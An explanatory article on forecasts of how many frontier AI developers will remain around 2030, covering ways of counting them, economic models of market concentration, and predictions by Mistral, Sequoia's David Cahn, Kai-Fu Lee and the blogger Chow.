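# Forecasts of consolidation among frontier AI developers

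## What counts as a frontier developer and as consolidation

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Few organisations can afford the data centres full of specialised chips needed to train the largest models, so economists, executives, investors and amateur forecasters have tried to predict how many developers will remain around 2030. Many expect consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of independent frontier developers or a growing share of capability, revenue or computing power in the hands of the largest few. The outcome would affect how easily developers could agree on safety rules and how much power a few companies would hold. The predictions are hard to compare because forecasters seldom count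 the same thing.

### Who trains frontier models in December 2026

Three American companies lead the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from its tests of AI models. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Many other developers trail them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work, covers models from eleven developers in the United States, China and Europe. Amazon (2026) added a model of its own to the field on 1 December and compared it with one from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, bringing the number of candidate frontier developers to thirteen.

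| Developer | Home | Larger company it belongs to | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | none | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | United States | none | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | SpaceX | Grok 4.7 |
| Meta | United States | Meta, owner of Facebook | Muse Wonder |
| Amazon | United States | Amazon | Ergo |
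| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | none | Inkling 2 |
| Moonshot AI | China | none | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z AI | China | none | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | none; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Alibaba | China | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Tencent | China | Tencent | Hy4 |
| Mistral | France | none | Mistral Large 4 |

Six of the thirteen developers are part of larger companies that can pay for training with income from other businesses. The other seven depend on investors and customers, and even they are only loosely independent. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes the industry's funding as circular, with rivals also acting as one another's customers and suppliers.

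Others draw the list differently. In March 2026, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, wrote of a "Frontier Five": Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) covers private companies for investors, so the list leaves out Google and Meta, and it includes two companies that are missing from the table above. A forecast that "two of the five will survive" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the five.

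### Distance from the leader in capability

The most intuitive way to count frontier developers is to include every developer whose best model is close to the best model available at the time. This requires choosing how to compare models and how large a gap to allow.

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46, while the best models from DeepSeek and Z AI each scored 32. If "close" means within five points of the top score, the frontier had two developers that day. If it means within twelve points, there were at least four, and within twenty-six, at least six. The next day Google began giving selected users a new model that scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). This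 raised the five-point count from two to three, although no company had entered the industry.

The choice of test matters about as much as the tolerance. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on version 5. Under a five-point rule, its developer would have counted as a frontier developer on the old version but not on the new one. There is some reason to trust the new version more, since private test sets or held-out answers make up 60 per cent of it. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a rival index, sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public benchmarks.

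Which developer leads depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, on a benchmark of commercially valuable work. On Surge AI's tax test, Meta and SpaceXAI finished above OpenAI and Google, while Moonshot's older Kimi K3 scored zero. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each led at least one of the nine tests in version 5. As the top scores get closer together, more companies gain or lose frontier status when the permitted gap from the top score changes slightly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models was shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed.

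Some forecasters prefer to measure distance from the frontier in months, but points on Epoch AI's index do not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It also finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on average, and by four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier has evidently been moving faster than its long-run trend. A limit set in points and a limit set in months will therefore not continue to include the same companies.

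Capability rules are also sensitive to release dates. In July 2026 six developers had a model above 50 on the version of the index then in use, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Google was not among the six. It had gone months without releasing a large new model, but few people would have said that it had left the frontier. A rule that counts any developer that came close to the leader at some point in the past year would avoid such temporary exclusions, but it would be slower to show real exits.

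### Distance from the leader in training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It tracks money and hardware, so it changes more slowly than benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a model as near the frontier if its training used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far.

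The number of frontier developers again depends heavily on the width of the compute band. In April 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus counted four frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* repeats that list and names four more labs (Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face) that would join it if their training compute grew roughly tenfold. Widening the band by that factor would therefore double the count. The four additional labs were also a poor guide to which developers would matter later, since two of them, Yandex and Hugging Face, are not among the thirteen candidates of 2026.

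Nobody outside the companies can apply this rule to December 2026 with much confidence. Developers often keep their training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI also counts models rather than developers, and one developer may train several large models in a year.

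### An absolute compute threshold

A fixed threshold is easier to write into law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", regardless of what anyone else has trained.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers train larger models. OpenAI had reached 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 with GPT-4. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected around thirty such models by the start of 2027.

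The fixed and relative compute rules can give different results as training runs grow. In September 2025 the largest known training run, for Grok 4, had used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The relative threshold, a tenth of that, was 5 × 10²⁵, which is lower than the fixed threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. After one year at that rate, the relative threshold would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, more than twice the fixed one. A developer that trained a model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in each of the two years would meet both thresholds the first time and only the fixed one the second time.

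Applied to the thirteen candidates, the rules give these counts:

| Rule | Who qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the top index score, 27 October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| The same, one day later | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Within 12 points, 27 October | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, perhaps others | at least 4 |
| Leads at least one of the index's nine tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot | 5 |
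| Within 26 points, 27 October | the above except perhaps Meta, plus DeepSeek and Z AI | at least 6 |
| More than a tenth of the largest training run | depends on undisclosed figures | unknown |
| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | probably most of the thirteen | up to 13 |

Whether Amazon counts as a frontier developer depends on where the reader draws the line. The company presents Ergo as a frontier open-weight model. Ergo passed 65 per cent of Amazon's own software tasks, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though it beat the previous generation of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on a separate index of agent tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

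### Five events that go by the name of consolidation

In a **merger**, two companies become one. This reduces the number of frontier developers only if both companies were frontier developers beforehand. When xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, it gained access to SpaceX's capital, but the number of frontier developers did not change.

**Purchase by a hyperscaler** means that a company that owns very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google, buys the developer outright, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The research team may carry on much as before, but the buyer now makes the decisions and owns both the chips and the models.

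In an **acqui-hire**, a larger company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. Acqui-hires are harder to see in the statistics because a count of registered companies still includes the startup, even though the people who would have trained its next model now work elsewhere.

**Falling behind** happens without a deal, when a company keeps training models but the leaders pull away. It is the most reversible of the five events. SpaceXAI returned to the frontier in August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Google followed in September with its first large proprietary model in over seven months, which scored 23 points above its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Anyone who had recorded Google as an exit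 in July would have had to remove that entry within three months.

**Deliberate withdrawal** is a company's decision to stop training the largest models while it still can train them, whether to save money or out of concern about safety. From outside, this can look the same as falling behind, because in both cases the company doesn't release its next large model. The difference matters to forecasters because a company that chose to stop may still have the chips and staff to start again.

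People who disagree about whether consolidation is under way are sometimes talking about different items on this list. In its review of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that "there was no consolidation of the race," citing fiercer competition and falling prices. This claim is about rivalry between developers, and it could be true even if there were many acqui-hires that year.

### The effective number of developers

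A plain count gives a company with 1 per cent of the market the same weight as one with 50. Economists often use a measure that takes size into account. Write each developer's share of the market as a fraction *s*, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. If five developers hold 20 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 and N is 5, the same as the plain count. If the shares are instead 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.335. N is then about 3.0, which means the market is about as concentrated as one with three equal firms.

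The measure distinguishes between events that change a plain count by the same amount. When developers with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the sum of squares rises by 2*ab*. In the example, a merger of any two companies reduces the plain count from five to four. A merger of the two smallest raises the sum of squares by 0.005 and lowers N from 2.99 to 2.94, while a merger of the two largest raises the sum by 0.32 and lowers N from 2.99 to 1.5.

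Very small developers hardly affect N, so nobody has to set an exact cutoff for how close to the frontier a developer must be. But someone still has to choose which shares to use. Shares of revenue, users and computing power can each give a different N for the same companies, and benchmark scores are not shares of anything. A plain count of developers is also sometimes more useful than N. If a safety agreement needs the signature of every developer able to build a dangerous model, a company with 5 per cent of revenue can block it just as well as one with 40 per cent.

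### What a usable forecast has to specify

To be scored later, a forecast needs a date, a counting rule, a region and a probability. Many predictions about frontier developers lack at least one of these. Region is easy to forget, but it changes the count. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the table has one European developer if DeepMind counts as American and two if it counts as European.

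The RAND question mentioned above, whether an American or a non-American entity will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, comes close to the standard. Forecasters supply the probabilities, but resolving the question still depends on figures that companies may never publish. Precise wording does not guarantee an answer either. In January 2025 Metaculus (2024) annulled a question about a compute threshold to which its forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance.

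The forecast "Only three labs will be left by 2030" gives a number and a rough date but is too vague to test. A testable version might be "There is a 40 per cent probability that, on 31 December 2030, at most three companies worldwide will have released a model in the preceding twelve months that is within five points of the top score on the Intelligence Index." It would also need to name the version of the index, because the move to version 5 affected the scores of open-weight developers.

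## What economic theory says about how many developers can survive

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running it for one more customer costs little. Most economic arguments about the number of developers start from this difference. A developer pays for chips, data and researchers before it sells anything, and much of this spending is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover if the model fails. The number of developers that can survive depends on the size of these costs relative to the market and on how hard developers compete on price.

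### The natural monopoly argument

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) divides a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which produces the general model, is the largest, and cost more than $100 million for GPT-4. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Inference, which is running the finished model, costs little per query. Pre-training costs the same however many people use the model, so the average cost of a query falls as use grows. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per query to run, a developer that answers 100 billion queries has an average cost of two cents per query, while a rival that answers 10 billion has an average cost of eleven. The smaller company would have to charge more than five times as much to break even.

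The law professor Tejas Narechania had made a similar argument a year earlier, using the economists' test for a natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply any quantity Q more cheaply than two firms that split it into Q₁ and Q₂:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If training costs F and each query costs c, one developer can serve all Q queries in the market for F + cQ. Two developers would together spend 2F + cQ, so the second adds only another training cost. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, thought machine learning probably had this cost structure. But he conceded that software's fixed costs were small next to a power plant's, so duplicating them would waste less. In a later interview, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, he also allowed for a natural oligopoly of a few firms.

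Narechania's second argument was that the first successful product collects data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. This now looks like the weaker of his two arguments. Vipra and Korinek already considered such effects minor in 2023. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Engineers have to build those problems, and having many users does little to help them.

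Vipra and Korinek expected concentration only at the frontier. They predicted intense competition behind it, where engineers with the necessary skills are easier to find and less computing power is needed.

In the summary of their paper's first version, Korinek and Vipra wrote that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly." They were more cautious in the November 2024 revision, *Concentrating Intelligence*, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025. There they described fierce competition and wrote that economies of scale "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future." They changed their description because the market had changed. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen labs had models that outranked the original GPT-4.

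Korinek and Vipra's account of costs stayed much the same, but they now described two opposing trends. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger. They did not predict whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

### From costs to a number of firms

The natural monopoly test identifies the cheapest way to supply a market, but how many firms stay in business also depends on how they compete.

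Under Bertrand competition, firms with identical products compete on price. They undercut each other until the price equals the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models such a market, in which any number of providers can develop the same technology at the same cost. If the development cost is above zero, no equilibrium has two or more providers, because each would do better by staying out. One provider enters if a monopolist's operating profit exceeds the development cost, and otherwise none does.

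In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. They compared this to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies entered the market and lost money for years before all but one or a few left.

Cournot competition is gentler. Each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price follows from the total. This may suit AI better if developers have to order computing capacity well before they sell it. Suppose that the price is p = a − bQ, where Q is total supply, and that each unit costs c to produce. A firm that supplies q earns a gross profit, before fixed costs, of

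(a − bQ − c)q

The firm increases its supply until one more unit would add nothing to this profit, which happens when a − c − bQ − bq = 0. If n identical firms do the same, then Q = nq, and each supplies

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The margin on each unit is then (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the margin by the quantity gives each firm's gross profit:

gross profit = S / (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² / b

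With one firm this equals S/4, so S is four times the gross profit of a monopolist. Let F be each firm's annual fixed cost. New firms enter as long as they can cover F, and entry stops when S/(n + 1)² = F. Solving for n gives

n = √(S/F) − 1

rounded down, since a fraction of a firm cannot enter.

If S is $800 billion a year, a monopolist would earn $200 billion before fixed costs. The value of S and the fixed costs below are illustrations, not estimates.

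| Annual fixed cost per firm (F) | S/F | Firms that can break even |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | 64 | 7 |
| $50 billion | 16 | 3 |
| $200 billion | 4 | 1 |

At a fixed cost of $50 billion, three firms would each earn $50 billion before fixed costs and break even. If a fourth entered, each would earn $32 billion before fixed costs and lose money. The result is close to the three or four developers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects, but other values of S and F would give a different number.

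Because of the square root, the number of firms changes slowly. Fixed costs must fall by three-quarters for the industry to go from three firms to seven. If S and F grow at the same rate, the number of firms stays the same, however large the industry becomes. If F triples every year while S only doubles, an industry that starts with three firms has room for two after one year and one after two years. After four years, even a monopolist would lose money. Korinek and Vipra left open whether S or F will grow faster.

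Free entry can also produce more firms than is best for society. The total benefit to customers and firms, after fixed costs, is (S/2) × n(n + 2)/(n + 1)² − nF. With S at $800 billion and F at $50 billion, this is $250 billion for one firm, about $256 billion for two and $225 billion for three. The third firm covers its costs, but it takes two-thirds of its sales from the other two. The calculation leaves out innovation, and Goldstein and Salib argue that the innovation from rivalry between AI developers is worth more than the duplicated spending.

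Estimates of F for 2030 vary widely. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) has a scenario in which the largest training runs cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. If each developer made one such run a year and had no other fixed costs, an S of $800 billion would support five firms at $18 billion a run, three at $38 billion, and none at $1 trillion.

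Researchers also disagree about what belongs in F. Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion and running costs of perhaps $5 billion. On those figures, training costs hardly limit entry. They acknowledge that frontier developers lose money overall, but attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. However, a developer that stopped doing research would soon fall behind the frontier, so most of that research spending belongs in F too. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training cost usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it.

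### Why a larger market may not admit more developers

The Cournot calculation treats F as a given, but developers choose how much to spend on training. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) bases a theory of industry concentration on this kind of choice. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology fixes them, like the cost of the smallest workable factory. Others, like research and advertising, are endogenous, meaning that firms decide how much to spend, and they spend more to win customers from one another.

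Developing a better product costs the same whether a million people buy it or a hundred million. As the market grows, the same improvement brings in more revenue, so each firm has reason to spend more on quality. Its rivals must match the spending or lose customers. Fixed costs therefore rise with the market, and existing firms use the extra revenue, which might have supported a new entrant, to compete with each other.

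Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a numerical example based on Sutton's equations. With exogenous costs only, the number of firms is √(S/σ), where S is the size of the market and σ is the sunk cost of entry. This formula has no "minus one" because it assumes a different demand curve. In their example σ is 101, and firms start to spend on quality once S reaches about 1,000, when the market supports about three firms. In a market ten times as large, the exogenous formula would give ten firms, but the equations with quality spending give about 2.7, and the number falls slowly towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Customers still gain in this example, because quality rises faster than price.

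Evidence from other industries mostly supports the theory. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that market growth lowered the minimum level of concentration faster where sunk costs were exogenous. George Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated in industries with exogenous sunk costs, but that this relationship did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research. These results concern the minimum concentration an industry can sustain, so they cannot predict whether it will have three firms or one.

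Frontier AI resembles the industries in which Sutton expected spending to escalate. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Developers can also predict how much a model will improve with more training compute, which makes the spending less risky. But escalating spending had not shut out newcomers by 2024. xAI reached the top three on a popular ranking within seventeen months of its founding because it was willing to spend what was needed.

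Sutton's later book on technology adds a condition by relating concentration to a parameter, alpha, that measures how much a firm can gain from its research spending, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*. Alpha would be high in AI if one expensive general-purpose model took customers in every line of work. It would be lower if coding, medicine and robotics each needed separate research, since a developer could then lead in one field without outspending developers in the others.

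Competition can also weaken the incentive to escalate spending on capability. In one version of the model in *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, two developers first choose how capable their systems will be and then set prices. Because they share the market, each has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a better system, and so gains less from improving it. Each might therefore spend less than a monopolist would, which would leave more room for a third firm than Sutton's argument suggests.

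### Differentiated products

The Bertrand and Cournot calculations above assume that customers see no difference between developers' models. Stewart, in *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of Sutton's book, notes that results from game theory are sensitive to such details. If different customers prefer different models, each developer can charge more than its running cost without losing all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival. More developers can then cover their fixed costs.

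Goldstein and Salib think AI models already differ in this way. One may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and some users prefer one chatbot's manner. Narechania had accepted the general point in 2022, giving the example of song recommendation services that could coexist because one matched genres and another matched lyrics.

Korinek and Vipra regarded the leading models as close substitutes. In November 2024, users comparing answers from the first- and fourth-ranked models would have preferred the first only about 58 per cent of the time. The models might have been so alike that users chose almost at random, or so different that each was clearly better for about half the requests. The market would support several developers only in the second case. In test results from October 2026, five developers each led at least one of nine tests. This is somewhat better evidence of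 real differences, though a lead on a test may be too small for customers to pay for.

### Customers who use several models

If customers stay with their first supplier out of habit, a new developer with a better model may still not sell enough to pay for training it. Korinek and Vipra listed this inertia among the forces that could tip the market to one company. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) tested whether businesses behave this way.

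A survey emailed to the mailing list of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute at the end of April 2025 received 323 complete, eligible responses by 3 June. About a third of the respondents were board members or top executives, and 58 per cent were in the United States. A fifth worked in education and another fifth in technology. About 87 per cent said their organisation used generative AI.

Of the 281 respondents who gave information about their models, 80.4 per cent said their organisation used more than one underlying model, with 19.9 per cent using two, 22.1 per cent using three and 38.4 per cent using four or more. Using several models was most common in technology (91.2 per cent) and least common in manufacturing (68.8 per cent). More than half of the organisations with a single model used ChatGPT. Using more than one cloud provider was less common, at 47.4 per cent of the 171 respondents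 to that question.

The response rate was 0.5 per cent, and people who join a Harvard mailing list on digital business are probably more interested in AI than most managers. The figures also count how many models a company uses, not how much it spends on each, so a company that spends 95 per cent of its AI budget with one developer and tries out three others belongs to the "four or more" group. Three of the four researchers worked at the consultancy Charles River Associates and had advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the team had collected the data.

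Even if the figures are right, their effect on the number of developers is unclear. Customers who already use several models are easier for an entrant to reach, but they can also move their spending quickly when a rival cuts its price. Tougher price competition leaves developers less money to cover fixed costs. Symeonidis found that it was associated with higher concentration in every type of British manufacturing industry he examined. Customers may also become less willing to switch models as AI moves deeper into their operations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that they might build infrastructure around one model and find it costly to leave.

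An established developer can also discourage entry. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an incumbent that publicly commits to a low fee before a rival decides whether to pay the cost of entering. The rival stays out if it could not recover that cost at the low fee. The incumbent could commit through a fixed price list or a long contract. In such a market, fewer developers would survive than the free-entry formula gives.

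### Cheap imitation and open-weight models

Goldstein and Salib object to the natural monopoly argument mainly because followers can catch up cheaply. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The figure excludes the research that made this possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now repeat the training without repeating the research. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. They argue that railways would not have been a very troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

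Vipra and Korinek were sceptical of imitation in 2023, when small models trained on ChatGPT's answers could copy its style on ordinary questions but lacked its range. Later followers such as DeepSeek did much better, so that objection is now much weaker.

But cheap imitation mainly adds developers behind the frontier and may reduce the number at the frontier. According to *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a supplier will train a model only if its margin on each unit of use, multiplied by expected use over the model's lifetime, covers the training cost. A good imitation that appears after six months cuts both the margin and the remaining use. In the Cournot example with F at $50 billion, the number of firms would fall from three to one if imitators took half of S.

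*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a market divided in this way. In its scenario, the cost of a "good enough" model falls towards $5 million by 2030, while the largest frontier runs cost thousands of times as much. Frontier developers then resemble luxury carmakers, who recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the best. If investors financed data centres expecting most customers to pay for frontier models, some of that investment will fail.

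Open-weight models put particular pressure on prices because customers can run them without paying the developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, they limit what the provider of a closed model can charge by giving its customers a better alternative. Developers of open-weight models may not need to recover their training costs from sales. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising. Such a company can stay at the frontier at a loss as long as its owners will fund it, and the formula for n does not apply to it. Six of the thirteen developers listed earlier could be in this position.

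Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario in which, by 2045, four frontier AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year and keep only 1 per cent of it, or $100 billion, as profit. A very large market can support several developers on small margins, unless competition in quality pushes up fixed costs as fast as sales, as it does in Sutton's theory.

### Returns from recursive self-improvement

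The Cournot calculation assumes that firms stay identical, so a lead in one year has no effect on the next. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would break this assumption. Korinek and Vipra call the mechanism an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version, which helps it progress faster still. The leader's product could eventually become so much better that rivals would lose their customers even if they could afford to train new models.

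A lead can grow in this way only if AI systems get better at research at least as fast as research gets harder. The leader must also keep rivals from gaining its advantage by hiring its staff, reading its published research or imitating its released models. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the feedback loop by requiring developers to share research results or give outsiders quick access to their best tools, although both measures could conflict with safety.

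Goldstein and Salib's account of training costs suggests smaller leads. Under the scaling laws they cite, a large increase in training compute produces only a modest improvement in capability, so a follower with far less compute can remain fairly close. SpaceXAI and Google returned to the frontier in 2026 after months behind, which also suggests that leads were not yet compounding quickly enough to shut out well-funded rivals. A developer that kept its best models for internal use could still build a lead that would not appear in public rankings.

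## Predictions by executives, investors and analysts

Economic theory can predict how many developers will survive only if the size of the market and the cost of competing in it are already known. Since 2023 several people who build or finance AI models have predicted a number anyway, usually between three and seven, and most of them had a financial stake in the outcome.

### Mistral's oligopoly

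In 2023 the founders of the French developer Mistral, among them researchers from DeepMind and Meta, told investors in their *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* that "an oligopoly is shaping up." They saw two barriers to entry: training a model took thousands of powerful machines and trillions of words of good text, and very few people had experience doing it. They expected most of the industry's value to go to companies that made models rather than to startups building products on top of them.

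Mistral's founders predicted an oligopoly in their pitch memo, but they didn't say how many developers would survive or give a date. They were raising money, and an oligopoly appeals to investors who can buy into one of its members. The founders promised to offer the best technology within four years. Smith and Lewin (2023) report in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that the memo helped to persuade backers including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

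A shortage of experienced researchers does not keep the number of developers fixed, because researchers can resign and start a new company, as Mistral's founders had just done. The need for money is a harder barrier to overcome. The founders expected to need another 200 million in 2024 to train models better than GPT-4.

### David Cahn's five finalists

By December 2024 David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, thought the field had narrowed to five "finalists". Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* lists them as Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five had matched GPT-4 or come close, while Inflection, Adept and Character had dropped out. Cahn expected the next round of training to need about ten times as much computing power, and he expected some of the five to fall behind during 2025.

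Korinek and Vipra had counted sixteen labs with models above the original GPT-4 a month before Cahn named his finalists, so matching GPT-4 can't have been his only criterion. In mid-2025, Cahn wrote that the finalists also "had sufficient capital to continue scaling," which means his list mainly identified the labs that could afford the next training run.

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* revised Cahn's earlier forecast. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek had joined the race, claiming an advantage in talent rather than computing power. Cahn now thought that computing power was becoming abundant and that good researchers were the bottleneck. His *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, named no finalists and predicted delays to data centres because suppliers of chips, generators and cooling units could not keep up. His view of what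 held developers back had changed twice in a year, which is a reason to distrust any forecast of the number of finalists that is based on a single bottleneck.

Sequoia had invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the original finalists, and in Safe Superintelligence, one of the newcomers. Both versions of the forecast were therefore favorable to companies it partly owned.

### Kai-Fu Lee's seven survivors

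In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor and the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, predicted a shakeout among AI developers in China and the United States. He expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to dominate in China, and thought xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might lead in the United States. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) links the Chinese shakeout to DeepSeek's release of a capable model that had supposedly cost far less to train than OpenAI's. Such cheap competition leaves other developers less revenue to cover their training costs.

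Lee left his own company, 01.AI, off the list. This seems to go against his interest, but it also justified a decision he had already made. TechNode reported that 01.AI, one of China's six leading model startups, had announced in January that it would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones. Lee also left out the other five startups in that group, including Moonshot, which by October 2026 had a higher-scoring model than DeepSeek.

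### Why investors back rivals

Investors often buy shares in several competing labs. By 2025 Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had both backed OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The blogger Chow (tmychow) asked in *The Intelligence Consolidation* whether such investors expected several labs to prosper together or didn't know which would win.

Several firms prosper together in proprietary trading, where companies trade with their own money. They protect their methods with non-compete agreements that can last three years. They also stop competing over some advantages once further spending brings little return, as with the microwave towers that carry prices between Chicago and New Jersey. Chow saw little of either in AI. California bans non-compete agreements, so methods spread as staff change jobs. More computing power improves a model at many tasks at once, so a specialist has no safe niche.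 On OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many developers' models, models stayed among the five most used for only about six weeks on average.

Chow then estimated what staying at the frontier would cost. GPT-4 had cost about $63 million to train. Keeping up the same rate of progress until 2028 would require training a model with roughly 300 times as much physical computing power, for about $19 billion. If a training run takes three months and a data centre lasts four years, the data centre could complete sixteen runs, so building it would cost up to 16 × $19 billion, or $304 billion. A lower ratio of building costs to chip costs, based on an xAI data centre in Atlanta, gives $152 billion. Even $152 billion would have used up Microsoft's cash reserves and a year of its free cash flow.

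Chow compared this with chipmaking, where 26 foundries could make 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s and only three could make 7-nanometre chips in 2020. The comparison may overstate the barrier, since an AI developer can rent a data centre instead of paying to build one, though it would still need the $19 billion.

In Chow's analysis, the number of survivors depends on how AI progresses:

- If progress stalls, open-weight models become good enough for most purposes, and the profits go to products, above all to one dominant consumer service.
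- If progress slows and depends on new research ideas, each lab may find its own speciality, and several survive.
- If more computing power keeps producing better models until they match human abilities in general, only a few labs can afford to continue, and most investments in the others become worthless.
- If AI goes far beyond human abilities, even an unremarkable lab might be enormously valuable, although ownership might no longer mean much.

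Owning stakes in several rival developers is most profitable in the second case, so Chow regarded it as a bet against scaling and thought it was a bad one.

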